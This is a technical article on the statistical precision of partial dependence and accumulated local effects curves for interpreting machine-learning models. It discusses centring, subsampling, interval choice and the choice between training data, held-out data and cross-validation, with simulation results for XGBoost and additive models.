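| Fitted model | Plotted curve for x₁ | Standard error at x₁ = 2, uncentred | Standard error at x₁ = 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9·x₁ + 3·x₂ | 0.9·x₁ + 3x̄₂ | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.9·x₁ + x₁·x₂ | (0.9 + x̄₂)·x₁ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.9·x₁ + 3·x₂ + x₁·x₂ | (0.9 + x̄₂)·x₁ + 3x̄₂ | 0.5 | 0.1 |

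In the last two models, x̄₂ affects the slope, which centring cannot correct. For the third model, applying the formula to the raw predictions gives a standard error five times too large if only the curve's shape matters. Centring each individual curve before applying the formula corrects the standard error.

Centring doesn't reduce the standard error everywhere, though. The second model's uncentred curve passes through zero at x₁ = 0 in every sample, so its standard error there is 0, but centring raises it to 0.1. The effect also depends on how the curves are centred. *PartialDependenceDisplay*, a plotting tool in the Python library scikit-learn, leaves curves uncentred by default. Its centring option makes every line start at zero, so the uncertainty is zero at the left edge and appears only further along.

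If the plotted feature doesn't interact with other features in the fitted model, its individual curves differ only in height. This follows from the additive form that Herbinger and colleagues describe. Centring removes the height differences, so a single explanation row would be enough to draw the centred PD curve exactly. Heiß and colleagues conclude that the estimation variance of a centred PD curve comes only from these interactions.

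In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, all of the standard error in the curves came from harmless vertical movement. They used a linear function of five features without interactions and did not centre the curves. The average standard error was 0.15 when they computed the curves on about 74 rows and 0.07 with 368 rows, close to the reduction that the square-root rule predicts.

Whether a model has interactions can also depend on the scale of its output. A logistic regression without interaction terms is additive in the log-odds, so its individual curves are parallel on that scale. They aren't parallel on the probability scale, because raising the log-odds by 1 moves one case from 50% to 73% and another from 98.2% to 99.3%. The centred curve therefore has estimation error on the probability scale but not on the log-odds scale.

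### From ten rows to a million

Heiß and colleagues isolated estimation error in an experiment that involved no fitted model at all. They computed PD curves directly on a known true function,

f = 10·sin(π·x₁·x₂) + 20·(x₃ − ½)² + 10·x₄ + 5·x₅,

with all features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They chose 50 sample sizes between 10 and 1,000,000 rows, drew 50 samples of each size, and compared the centred curves with the exact ones. Model error was zero by design.

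X₁ interacts with X₂ inside the sine, and the squared error of its partial dependence curve fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. The error of the curve for X₄, which has no interactions, was negligible at every sample size, including ten rows.

The function is simple enough that we can calculate how large these errors should be. For X₁, the variance of the centred individual curves, averaged over the feature's range, is about 1.8. The typical error is therefore 0.42 with 10 rows, 0.04 with 1,000 and 0.001 with a million, on a curve whose highest and lowest points are about 7 units apart. For X₄, the individual curves have a variance of about 15.5 before centring. With 10 rows, this would typically shift the uncentred curve by 1.2 units, but centring removes the error completely.

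The contrast between the two features is less clear with fitted models. Heiß and colleagues trained XGBoost, a popular method for boosted trees, on data from the same function, once with tuned settings and once with settings chosen to overfit. They then held each model fixed and recomputed its centred curves on 30 new samples. The estimation variances were:

| Rows per curve | Overfitted, X₁ | Overfitted, X₄ | Tuned, X₁ | Tuned, X₄ |
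|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0146 | 0.0150 | 0.0039 | 0.0006 |
| 1,250 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |

Using five times as many rows reduced the variance to about a fifth, as expected. But in the overfitted models, the curve for X₄ was as imprecise as the curve for X₁, although X₄ interacts with nothing in the true function f. Heiß and colleagues attribute this to interactions that XGBoost learned but that are not in f. Tuning removed most of the effect.

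For X₁, the true function's curve would have an estimation variance of about 0.007 with 250 rows. The overfitted models had twice that variance and the tuned models about half, which suggests that tuning also weakened the real interaction. A small standard error therefore doesn't show that a model is good, because an algorithm that cannot represent interactions produces a perfectly stable centred curve whatever the true function is.

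The variances in this experiment are small. A variance of 0.0150 corresponds to a typical error of 0.12, whereas the true effect of X₄ rises by 10 over its range. Even for the overfitted models with 250 rows, estimation variance made up only 13% of the total variance of the X₁ curve. The rest came from differences between refits.

### Small samples from large data sets

With a million rows and 100 grid values, a PD curve requires 100 million predictions, so analysts and software often save time by using a random subsample. With a subsample of 100 rows, the estimation variance is σ²(v)/100, no matter how many rows are left out. For X₁ in the function above, cutting a million rows to 100 raises the typical error from about 0.001 to 0.13.

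Some software subsamples the data by default. The reference page of the R package DALEX, *Dataset Level Variable Profile as Partial Dependence or Accumulated Local Dependence Explanations*, lists a default of 100 rows, and users must set N = NULL to include all of them. DALEX calls another package, ingredients, whose partial dependence function uses 500 rows by default when users call it directly. The same model and data can therefore give curves whose standard errors differ by a factor of 2.2, depending on the function used. scikit-learn also has a subsampling setting, with a default of 1,000, but it only limits how many individual curves appear in the plot. The average still uses the full data set.

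Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, measured how using fewer rows changes importance estimates on 96 real data sets. They used PD functions to split the predictions of XGBoost models into contributions from single features and from combinations of features, and defined the importance of each contribution as its average absolute size. Importances differed from the full-data values by more than 30% in 18 data sets with 50 rows, and in 9 with 100 rows. These counts suggest that 100 rows are often enough but sometimes clearly too few. They do not give the error at particular points of a curve, because importance is an average over the whole data set.

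Liu and colleagues advise analysts who must subsample to compare the curves from, say, 100 and 200 rows. This check is easy but can understate the error. If the 200 rows include the first 100, the typical difference between the two curves is σ(v)/√200, about 30% smaller than the standard error of the 100-row curve. The standard-error formula estimates the 100-row curve's precision directly, using only those 100 rows.

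For tree models, subsampling is often unnecessary. A tree gives every case in a leaf the same prediction, so its PD at v is a sum of the predictions of the leaves compatible with v, each weighted by the share of explanation rows whose other features fit that leaf. FastPD, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, computes these shares once and reuses them for every value of v. Its running time grows with the number of explanation rows plus the number of evaluation points, instead of their product, and the result is identical to ordinary PD. With the same 8,000 rows used as explanation rows and evaluation points, FastPD took 1.26 seconds to compute the PD functions for all combinations of seven features. The two methods in the comparison whose running time grows with the product took 295 and 13,722 seconds.

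An older shortcut for trees is faster still but changes the estimate. At a split on any feature other than the plotted one, it follows both branches and weights them by the shares of training rows that took each. For example, if the tree has already split on living area, the shares at a later split on the number of rooms might come only from large houses. The result mixes in the effects of correlated features, and Liu and colleagues show that this kind of error can persist even with unlimited data. In their comparison, the shortcut missed the 30% mark in 33 of the 96 data sets, more than plain subsampling with 50 rows did. scikit-learn uses such a method, "recursion", by default for the tree models that support it. Analysts can avoid it by choosing the "brute" method, which averages over the rows they supply.

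For other models, analysts can choose the subsample more carefully. Baniecki and colleagues use kernel thinning, an algorithm that searches for a small set of rows whose distribution closely resembles that of the full data set. The measure of resemblance is the largest difference between a function's average on the subset and its average on the full data, across a large class of smooth functions. If this difference is small and the model is reasonably smooth, the average prediction should also be similar in both. They reduced 20,000 rows to 128 in less than a second.

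They tested the method on PD for XGBoost models across 30 data sets, repeating each selection 33 times. Thinned samples approximated the PD curves and two-feature PD surfaces better than random samples of the same size on every data set. Across all the explanation methods they tried, thinning often matched the accuracy of a random sample two to three times as large. By the square-root rule, that means roughly 30% to 40% less error than a random sample of the same size. Choosing representative rows by clustering, a common alternative, did not consistently improve how well the sample matched the data.

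Baniecki and colleagues measured accuracy against curves computed from a much larger set of validation rows, usually all of them. Thinning therefore reduces the error that subsampling adds, but not the error that comes from the full data set being a finite sample. The standard-error formula no longer applies to a thinned sample, because it assumes independent rows and the algorithm selects them jointly.

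## Why do accumulated local effects need more data?

Each point of a PD curve averages over all n explanation rows, whereas an ALE curve uses each row only in the interval that contains its feature value. With 250 rows and 100 intervals, each local average uses only two or three rows. The method then adds these averages from left to right, so an error in one interval also shifts every later point of the curve.

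The resulting loss of precision depends on the fitted model. If the predictions change gradually with the feature, an ALE curve can be about as precise as a PD curve from the same rows. If they jump, as the predictions of decision trees do, the variance of the ALE curve can be a hundred times larger.

### Adding up small averages

Hold the model and the interval boundaries fixed, and suppose that every interval contains at least one row. A row in interval k contributes one number, the change in its prediction between the two boundaries. Let σₖ² be the variance of this change among the cases in the interval. The average of nₖ independent changes then has variance σₖ²/nₖ. Different intervals contain different rows, so their errors are independent and the variances add up:

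Var_D[ALEₙ(v; f̂)] = Σₖ σₖ² / nₖ,

where the sum runs up to the interval of v. Heiß and colleagues derive this formula and average it over refits and possible row counts. If all intervals hold the same number of rows, nₖ is n/K, and the variance becomes

(K/n) · Σₖ σₖ².

Doubling K halves the number of rows used to compute each average. This does not necessarily double the variance of the curve, because predictions usually change less across a narrower interval, which makes σₖ² smaller.

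As with centred PD curves, the variance comes only from interactions. If the feature has no interactions in the fitted model, the prediction changes by the same amount for every row in an interval, so σₖ² is zero and one row per interval is enough.

An analyst can estimate the standard error by replacing σₖ² with the sample variance of the changes in each interval. In the four-row example, the changes were −0.1 and 0.9 in the lower interval and 0.9 and 2.9 in the upper one, so the sample variances are 0.5 and 2. Dividing each by 2, the number of rows in each interval, and adding the results gives 1.25. The estimated standard error at the right end is the square root of this, about 1.12, which is close to the 1.26 estimated for the PD curve. The calculation requires at least two rows in every interval, and with only two it is very rough.

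If the analyst fixes the boundaries in advance, the number of rows in each interval is random. Uneven counts increase the variance, because intervals with few rows add more error than intervals with many rows remove. For 250 rows and 100 equally likely intervals, K/n is 0.4, but the average of 1/nₖ over the non-empty intervals is about 0.5. The decomposition by Heiß and colleagues has a separate variance term for the random allocation of rows, which measures how much the expected curve depends on the allocation. With fixed boundaries, this term is zero as long as no interval is empty, because each local average then has the same expected value however many rows it includes.

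### Empty intervals and wide intervals

Empty intervals are common in small samples. With 250 rows and 100 equally likely intervals, about eight are empty on average, but with 1,250 rows there are almost never any. The ALE formula gives no value for an empty interval, so the software has to fill one in. Suppose the software assumes no change across empty intervals, and the model's prediction is x₁, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The curve should rise by 1, but on average it rises by 0.92. The number of empty intervals also varies between samples, which gives the rise a standard deviation of about 0.02. Empty intervals therefore cause both bias and extra variance, even for a feature without interactions.

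Placing the boundaries at quantiles of the sample avoids most empty intervals if there are at least as many rows as intervals. The drawback, according to the textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, is that the intervals can have very different lengths. For example, if most incomes are low and a few are very high, the last intervals may cover half the axis with only a handful of rows.

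The other estimation bias, which Heiß and colleagues call discretization bias, comes from the width of the intervals. The theoretical ALE curve averages slopes at exact feature values, but the estimate moves each row to the two boundaries of its interval, even when those values are unusual for that row. Let the model be x₁²·x₂, where x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and x₂ always equals x₁. The slope at x₁ = z is 2z², so the theoretical curve rises by 2/3. With one interval, each row's change is x₂, which averages only 1/2. With K equal intervals, the expected rise is 2/3 − 1/(6K²), so using ten intervals instead of one reduces the bias from −0.17 to −0.002. If the features were independent, the curve would have no such bias at the interval boundaries, because the average change would not depend on which rows the interval contains.

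More intervals reduce the discretization bias but leave fewer rows in each interval. Apley and Jingyu Zhu, his co-author on the 2020 journal version of the ALE paper, proved that for a fixed set of K intervals, the estimate converges to the population curve for those intervals as the number of rows, n, grows. That curve in turn converges to the theoretical ALE as K grows. Heiß and colleagues summarise the result: the estimate approaches the theoretical ALE if both n and K grow and n grows fast enough relative to K.

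### A smooth model and a model that jumps

We can apply the variance formula to simple models to see when a large K does harm. Let x₁ be uniform between 0 and 1, let x₂ be independent of x₁ with mean 0 and variance 1, and divide the range of x₁ into K equal intervals with n/K rows each. We want to estimate how much the curve rises from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 1.

The smooth model is x₁ + x₁·x₂. Across an interval of width 1/K, the prediction changes by (1 + x₂)/K, which has variance 1/K². Summing the variances over K intervals gives K · (1/K²) = 1/K, and multiplying by K/n gives 1/n, which doesn't depend on the number of intervals.

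The jumping model is x₁ up to 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ above it. The change in prediction across an interval is the same for all rows, except in the interval that contains the jump, where it varies with x₂ and has variance 1. Only the n/K rows in that interval determine the estimated height of the jump, so the variance of the curve at the right end is K/n.

A third model jumps up by x₂ at 0.4 and back down by x₂ at 0.5. The two jumps cancel within each row, so the PD curve rises by exactly 1 in every sample. ALE estimates the two jumps from different rows, so their errors do not cancel, and its estimate of the rise has variance 2K/n.

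| Model | Variance of the PD rise | Variance of the ALE rise | ALE with K = 100, n = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1/n | 1/n | 0.004 |
| One jump | 1/n | K/n | 0.4 |
| Jump up and back | 0 | 2K/n | 0.8 |

The true rise is 1 for all three models, but the standard error of the ALE curve is 0.06 for the smooth model, 0.63 for the single jump and 0.89 for the double jump. Even for the smooth model, ALE is as precise as PD only over the full range. Halfway along, the variance of the rise is 0.5/n for ALE and 0.25/n for PD.

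Trees and tree ensembles predict in steps, so they resemble the jumping models, but to different degrees. If an ensemble approximates the smooth model with J equal steps in separate intervals, the variance is K/(J·n). With ten steps it is 0.04 in the example, and with a step in every interval it returns to 1/n. Variance can therefore be a problem for a single tree with a few large steps or an overfitted ensemble whose predictions go up and down repeatedly, but it is not much of a problem for an ensemble with many small steps in the same direction.

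A larger data set may not help if the analyst increases K in proportion. Apley considers this choice when comparing the computation required by PD and ALE, since it keeps the average number of rows per interval constant. The variance for the smooth model still falls with 1/n. For the single jump, n does not grow fast enough relative to K, so the variance stays at 0.4 if each interval always holds 2.5 rows, even with a million rows in total.

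### Measured variances for trees and splines

Heiß and colleagues computed ALE curves for the same tuned and overfitted XGBoost models that they used for PD, at 100 fixed grid points. The estimation variances were:

| Rows per curve | Overfitted, X₁ | Overfitted, X₄ | Tuned, X₁ | Tuned, X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.14 | 3.84 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| 1,250 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.011 | 0.008 |

For the overfitted models and 250 rows, these variances are more than 200 times those of the PD curves. For X₄, whose curve should rise by 10, the typical error is about 2, compared with 0.12 for PD. A single jump would explain a factor of only about 100, or 125 with uneven row counts, which suggests that the overfitted models contain many jumps that cancel within each row, as in the third model above. Tuning reduced the variance by a factor of more than 40, but the tuned curves were still much less precise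 than the corresponding PD curves.

Using five times as many rows cut the variance to between a ninth and a fifth of its original value. The variance could plausibly fall by more than a factor of five because, with 250 rows, some intervals are empty and many contain only one row.

The same study also fitted generalised additive models, which build predictions from smooth curves called splines. The variances reported here are totals, which include differences between refits. For X₁ and 250 held-out rows, switching from PD to ALE roughly doubled the variance for the overfitted spline models, from 0.19 to 0.39. For the overfitted XGBoost models, the variance rose about 42-fold, from 0.11 to 4.66. So although the spline models' PD curves were less stable than those of XGBoost, their ALE curves were far more stable, as expected from the calculation for smooth and jumping models.

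These figures are rough because they come from 30 refits with 30 explanation samples each. For a test function based on a formula for wave interference, the measured estimation variance (2.36) exceeded the total variance (1.91), although the true estimation variance is part of the total and cannot exceed it. Heiß and colleagues suspect that the cause is unstable assignment of rows to intervals.

Trees can give accurate ALE curves. Apley fitted a single tree with 100 leaves to 200 rows in which the outcome was exactly x₁ + x₂² and the two features were strongly correlated. The ALE curves were close to the true effects. The PD curves were much less accurate because the tree predicted badly for combinations of x₁ and x₂ that did not occur in the data. The outcome had no noise and no interactions, so the tree was unlikely to learn large false interactions. With noisy data and nearly independent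 features, PD would have the advantage.

### What happens as the sample grows

In their experiment without fitted models, Heiß and colleagues also computed ALE curves on the known function. The error for X₁, which has an interaction, was closer to K/n in small samples and came closer to 1/n as the sample grew. Because the function is smooth, the formula predicts a variance of order 1/n once all intervals contain rows. In smaller samples, empty intervals add error.

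The results differed for X₄, which has no interactions. PD estimated the shape of its curve almost perfectly even from ten rows. The ALE error was substantial until n reached K, then dropped sharply to a negligible level. Heiß and colleagues suggest that bias from empty intervals explains this pattern, because n = K is the smallest sample size at which every interval could contain a row. One row per interval is enough for X₄, since all rows in an interval would show the same change.

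The sharpness of the drop also suggests that the interval boundaries were set at each sample's quantiles. With 100 fixed, equally likely intervals and 100 rows, about 37 intervals would still be empty on average, and the error would fall more gradually. In either case, the ALE curve can be badly wrong even for a feature with a straight-line effect if the analyst chooses more intervals than rows.

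### Better intervals and better slopes

Three newer methods still add up local effects but estimate them differently. *DALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou, 2022) replaces the difference in predictions between interval boundaries with the model's slope at each observed row. It averages these slopes within each interval and multiplies by the interval's width. DALE never changes a row's feature values, so wide intervals do not require predictions for unusual cases. In the example with x₁²·x₂, a single interval gives the correct rise of 2/3 because the rows are spread evenly. More generally, Gkolemis and colleagues prove that DALE is unbiased if the prediction is linear in the feature within each interval, and warn that it may be biased otherwise.

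DALE also saves computing time, because one calculation gives the slopes for all features and the analyst can regroup the slopes into any number of intervals. But it requires a model with usable slopes. The slope of a decision tree is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist, so DALE would draw a flat line.

A year later, Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, in *RHALE*, used the same slopes to choose intervals of different widths. The slopes in an interval vary because cases with the same feature value differ and because the average slope changes across the interval. The variance from the first source, weighted by interval width, has the same total however the axis is divided, so minimising the total variance finds intervals in which the average slope is nearly constant. RHALE searches for the best division with dynamic programming and slightly favours wide intervals. It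 typically requires each interval to contain at least a twentieth of the rows, which limits K to 20 at any sample size. Where the effect is a straight line, one wide interval can replace many narrow ones without adding bias.

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, kept ALE's intervals but estimated each slope from more predictions. Their method, A2D2E, places a small cube around every row, with one dimension per feature, and predicts at each corner. The slope is the average prediction on the upper face minus the average on the lower face, divided by the edge length. This smooths out some local irregularities and also works for non-differentiable models. But the number of corners doubles with each added feature, so a cube has 256 corners for 8 features and over a million for 20.

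The three papers measured accuracy against different targets:

| Method | Reference curve | Does the error include model error? |
|---|---|---|
| DALE | Exact ALE of a known function | No |
| DALE, bike rentals | The same network's curve with 200 intervals | No |
| RHALE | Known function, a million rows and 1,000 intervals | No |
| RHALE, house prices | The same network's curve from all 15,639 training rows, with 80 intervals | No |
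| A2D2E, fitted models | True components of additive functions | Yes |
| A2D2E, choice of K | ALE of a known function | No |

In the DALE test with a known function, predictions changed rapidly for unusual feature combinations. With five intervals, ALE's mean squared error was 78% of the variance of the true curve, while DALE's was below 10%. With 50 intervals, both curves were inaccurate because each interval contained too few rows. In the bike-rental data, with 25 intervals for the hour of the day, the same error measure was 79% for ALE and 3% for DALE. The reference in that test was estimated from the same data, so the comparison shows the effect of widening the intervals but not the error from having a limited number of rows.

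Gkolemis and colleagues tested RHALE with samples of 500 rows. For a function with five straight segments of different lengths, its slopes were more accurate than those from any fixed number of equal intervals. For a smoothly curved function, its accuracy was close to that of the best fixed number, which an analyst would not know in advance. On the house-price data, with samples of 1,000 rows, RHALE was again close to the best fixed number. These tests measured the error of the average slope within intervals, which does not directly give the error of the accumulated curve.

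Chang and Chang compared A2D2E with other methods on nearest-neighbour models, whose predictions can also jump. With strongly correlated features, A2D2E had a lower error than ALE for all six test functions. For the simplest function, its error was 0.091, compared with 0.122 for ALE. DALE's error for that function was about 0.2, the same as a flat line would give, so the test mainly confirms that DALE is unsuitable for such models.

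The results for independent features are more informative about ALE's need for data, because the population PD and ALE curves of a fitted model then have the same shape and so the same model error. With 40 intervals and 100 rows per feature in the model, ALE's total error was 1.2 to 3.6 times that of PD. A2D2E reduced the gap, but PD was the most accurate method for all six functions.

When Chang and Chang varied the number of intervals on a known function with 1,000 rows, A2D2E and DALE performed almost identically. Their errors were lowest with five intervals, at about 1.6, compared with 10.0 for ALE. With 40 intervals, all three methods had an error of about 5.0. Better slopes allow wider intervals, which contain more rows, but they help little if the intervals stay narrow.

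## Should the curve be computed on training data, held-out data or by cross-validation?

Analysts usually have a single data set for both training a model and computing its curve. Suppose it has 1,250 rows. Using every row for both purposes gives the model and the curve as much data as possible, but the rows used for the curve are not independent of the model. Holding out a fifth of the rows for the curve keeps those rows independent of the model, but leaves only 1,000 rows for training and 250 for the curve. A third option is five-fold cross-validation, in which the analyst divides the rows into five equal parts, called folds, trains a model on four of them and computes its curve on the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each fold has been used once for a curve, then averages the five curves.

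### The arguments for each choice

The usual argument for held-out rows comes from performance testing. A model that has memorised its training rows predicts them better than it predicts new cases, so its error on those rows is misleadingly low. Dandl, Biecek and colleagues, in *Model Interpretation*, a chapter of an online textbook, therefore require test data for explanations that use the model's error. They consider the difference between training and test data "less pronounced" for PD and individual curves, which use only predictions, although their PD example uses held-out rows. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) is stricter about SHAP values, which divide a single prediction into contributions from the features. It computes them on a separate set of rows, arguing that training rows would inflate the contributions of features the model has memorised.

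The main argument for training rows is that there are more of them. Heiß and colleagues note that Friedman and Apley both computed their curves on training data, and that much of the common software does too, often without a stated reason. In *Partial dependence plot*, a thread on the fast.ai forum, one user reports that the choice has made no difference in practice, but suggests training rows if the validation set is very small. *OTCliM* (2024), a study of optical turbulence in the atmosphere, gives two other reasons for computing SHAP values on training rows. Predictions are closer to the observed outcomes there, and the final model often uses all the available data, leaving no other rows. The lack of other rows is a real constraint, but the closer fit is a weak reason because some of it may be memorised noise.

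Okoli (2024), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, argues that the curve should be computed on the full data set rather than on a training or test subset. Developers split the data to choose and evaluate a model, then train a final model on all the rows, using the settings that worked best, and put that model into service. Okoli argues for explaining this final model because a curve from the development stage describes a model that nobody will use. The argument depends on the earlier validation being sound. For data sets too small to split, which in Okoli's view include most with fewer than 2,000 rows, Okoli recommends refitting the model on many resampled versions of the data.

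Cross-validation wastes less data than a single split. Molnar and colleagues make this point about their learner-PD, where they compute each refit's curve on the rows left out of that refit. Across all the refits, more of the data serves as explanation data than with one small held-out set. Researchers also use cross-validation for ALE. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026), for example, trains a random forest on four folds and computes the ALE curves on the fifth.

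### Why training rows break the proof

Molnar and colleagues prove that PD has no estimation bias when the explanation rows are new draws from the population. Training rows do not meet this condition because the model was fitted to them, so a curve computed on them can be biased.

We can work out what the resulting bias consists of. Train the model without row i, and call the result f̂₋ᵢ. This model is independent of row i, so its prediction at (v, wᵢ) has the same expected value as its prediction at (v, W), where W comes from a new case. Now add row i to the training set, and let δ be the change in the model's prediction at any given point. If the algorithm treats all rows alike, then

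estimation bias at v = E[ δ(v, wᵢ) ] − E[ δ(v, W) ].

The bias is therefore how much a training row raises the prediction, on average, at its own values of the other features, minus how much it raises the prediction for a new case.

We can expect this difference to be small for two reasons. First, a row mainly affects predictions close to its own position, but PD moves the row to v, which is usually somewhere else. Second, rows with unexpectedly high outcomes pull nearby predictions up and rows with unexpectedly low outcomes pull them down, so these effects largely cancel in the average. They don't cancel in the training error, because each row pulls the prediction towards its own outcome, which reduces the error whether that outcome is high or low. A model's training error can therefore be far too optimistic while its PD curve on the same rows is almost unbiased.

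ALE still has the second protection but less of the first, because it moves each row only to the edges of its own interval, where the row influences the model most.

For simple models, the bias also shrinks quickly as the data set grows. In the earlier example with an interaction coefficient c, the estimation bias at x₁ = 2 was twice the covariance of c and x̄₂, or 0.01 with 100 rows. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. If each standard deviation falls in proportion to 1/√n and the correlation stays the same, the bias falls in proportion to 1/n, to 0.0008 with 1,250 rows. Random error falls only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias becomes smaller relative to it. An overfitted model may not follow this pattern, because its predictions may depend heavily on individual rows at any sample size.

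The same problem does serious harm in econometrics. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) attributes overfitting bias to dependence between a fitted function's error and the data reused for the final estimate. In its simulations, inference is often unreliable without cross-fitting, which rotates folds as cross-validation does. Unlike PD, however, such estimators typically use the outcomes again in the second step. The size of the bias for PD and ALE is therefore a separate question, which Heiß and colleagues investigated by simulation.

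### How the simulation worked

They generated data from three known functions:

| Name used here | True function | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁·x₂ | 4 standard normal; x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 |
| Friedman | 10·sin(π·x₁·x₂) + 20·(x₃ − ½)² + 10·x₄ + 5·x₅ | 7 independent, uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Wave | √(x₁² + x₂² + 2·x₁·x₂·cos(θ₁ − θ₂)) | 6 independent: two amplitudes, two angles and two others |

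Each set of features included two that had no effect on the outcome. The noise had a standard deviation one-fifth that of the outcome, so it accounted for about 4% of the outcome's variance.

Heiß and colleagues trained XGBoost and generalised additive models on these data, the latter with spline terms for single features and for pairs. They made a tuned and an overfitted version of each. They tuned the settings in 200 automated trials on separate data. For the overfitted versions, they manually chose settings that gave good predictions on training rows and comparatively poor ones on new rows.

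They used data sets of 1,250 and 10,000 rows and compared three strategies. With the smaller size, the rows were divided as follows:

| Strategy | Models | Training rows per model | Explanation rows per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rows | 1 | 1,250 | The same 1,250 |
| Held-out rows | 1 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Cross-validation | 5 | 1,000 | 250, different for each model |

The first strategy corresponds to Okoli's proposal, since both use all the rows to train the model and to compute the curve. The sample sizes are also realistic by Okoli's standards. A rule of thumb of 200 training rows per feature gives 1,000 training rows for five features, and an 80/20 split then gives 250 held-out rows.

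Heiß and colleagues repeated every combination 30 times, each time with new data and new models. They computed PD and ALE curves at 100 fixed points, centred them, and left out the two end points. They computed the reference curves from the true function, using 10,000 new rows. For ALE, the reference used the same intervals as the estimates, so the comparison excluded the bias from interval width.

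### Bias from training rows

For PD, the choice of rows barely affected the bias. With 10,000 rows of the Correlated data, tuned XGBoost had a typical bias of 0.414 for X₁ on training rows, 0.420 on held-out rows and 0.422 with cross-validation. This large bias comes from the model and is present under all three strategies. The corresponding biases for the tuned additive models were 0.021, 0.023 and 0.023. Heiß and colleagues found no systematic difference between the strategies for the overfitted models either, and they call any bias from training rows empirically negligible.

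This comparison does not isolate the estimation bias, because the model in the training-row strategy is fitted to 25% more data, which could reduce its model bias and hide a small estimation bias. A direct test would compare each model's curve on its training rows with the same model's curve on a very large new sample. With 30 repetitions, the estimated bias also has a standard error of about 0.05 for overfitted XGBoost and X₁ in the Friedman function. A smaller bias could easily go unnoticed, but it would hardly matter on a curve that spans about 7 units.

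With 1,250 rows, ALE curves often had clearly less bias when computed on training data than on held-out data. For X₁ and tuned XGBoost in the Correlated data, the reported errors and variances imply a bias of 0.088 on training data, 0.147 on held-out data and 0.155 with cross-validation. Heiß and colleagues attribute the difference to empty intervals. Cross-validation does not remove this bias, because each of its five curves also uses only 250 rows and averaging cannot remove a bias they all share. For the same feature, the mean squared error with the tuned additive models was 0.0022 on training data, 0.0148 on held-out data and 0.0103 with cross-validation.

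Pooling rows from all the folds before averaging might help. An analyst could compute each row's change in prediction with the model that was not trained on that row, then average the changes from all 1,250 rows within each interval. Almost no interval would then be empty. Heiß and colleagues averaged complete curves instead, so their results do not show how well pooling would work.

### Variance under the three strategies

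The strategies differed much more in variance. These are the total variances of the XGBoost curves for X₁ with 1,250 rows:

| Curve and model | Function | Training rows | Held-out rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD, overfitted | Correlated | 0.0817 | 0.0857 | 0.0505 |
| | Friedman | 0.0862 | 0.1120 | 0.0460 |
| | Wave | 0.0664 | 0.0855 | 0.0426 |
| PD, tuned | Correlated | 0.0113 | 0.0123 | 0.0090 |
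| | Friedman | 0.0217 | 0.0280 | 0.0190 |
| | Wave | 0.0270 | 0.0349 | 0.0230 |
| ALE, overfitted | Correlated | 0.1012 | 0.5281 | 0.1520 |
| | Friedman | 1.0248 | 4.6600 | 0.6573 |
| | Wave | 0.4473 | 1.9073 | 0.3113 |
| ALE, tuned | Correlated | 0.0088 | 0.0263 | 0.0077 |
| | Friedman | 0.0337 | 0.0937 | 0.0299 |
| | Wave | 0.0356 | 0.0752 | 0.0344 |

Held-out rows gave the highest variance in every case. For PD, the variance was 5% to 30% higher than with training rows. For ALE, it was two to five times as high.

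Compared with using training rows, cross-validation reduced the variance of PD by 36% to 47% when XGBoost was overfitted, but by only 12% to 20% when it was tuned. Its effect on the variance of ALE was less consistent, and it increased that variance for the overfitted models in the Correlated data.

Lower variance improves the curve only slightly when model bias is large. For tuned XGBoost and X₁ in the Correlated data, the mean squared error of PD was 0.281 on training rows, 0.301 on held-out rows and 0.295 with cross-validation. Almost all of this error is squared model bias, so the choice of rows hardly affects it. The choice matters more when bias is small, as it was for one of the dummy features in the Wave data. Its true effect was zero, but the overfitted XGBoost models showed a false effect. The mean squared error of its PD curve was 0.0030 on training rows, 0.0039 on held-out rows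 and 0.0014 with cross-validation.

The additive models gained less from cross-validation, even when they were overfitted. For X₃ in the Friedman function, the variances of the PD curves were:

| Overfitted model | Rows | Training rows | Held-out rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1,250 | 0.1289 | 0.2073 | 0.1090 |
| Additive | 10,000 | 0.0086 | 0.0117 | 0.0086 |
| XGBoost | 1,250 | 0.0310 | 0.0419 | 0.0167 |
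| XGBoost | 10,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0057 | 0.0028 |

A plausible reason is that additive models respond smoothly to changes in the training data, so averaging five refits, each with one fold left out, gives almost the same curve as one fit to all the rows. Trees can choose different splits when a few rows change, so averaging several refits removes some of the accidental splits.

With 10,000 rows, each held-out set contains 2,000 rows and almost no intervals are empty, but using held-out data can still increase the variance of the ALE curve. For overfitted XGBoost and the same feature, X₃, the variance was 0.0299 on training rows, 0.0803 on held-out rows and 0.0183 with cross-validation.

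### Model variance and estimation variance

Heiß and colleagues split these totals for XGBoost and data sets of 1,250 rows by recomputing each fixed model's curve on 30 new samples. The samples had the size that each strategy would use. For overfitted XGBoost and X₁ in the Friedman function, the results were:

| Curve | Strategy | Total variance | Model variance | Estimation variance | Estimation share |
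|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | Training rows | 0.0862 | 0.0833 | 0.0029 | 3% |
| PD | Held-out rows | 0.1120 | 0.0974 | 0.0146 | 13% |
| PD | Cross-validation | 0.0460 | 0.0432 | 0.0028 | 6% |
| ALE | Training rows | 1.0248 | 0.4286 | 0.5962 | 58% |
| ALE | Held-out rows | 4.6600 | 1.5201 | 3.1399 | 67% |
| ALE | Cross-validation | 0.6573 | 0.0846 | 0.5727 | 87% |

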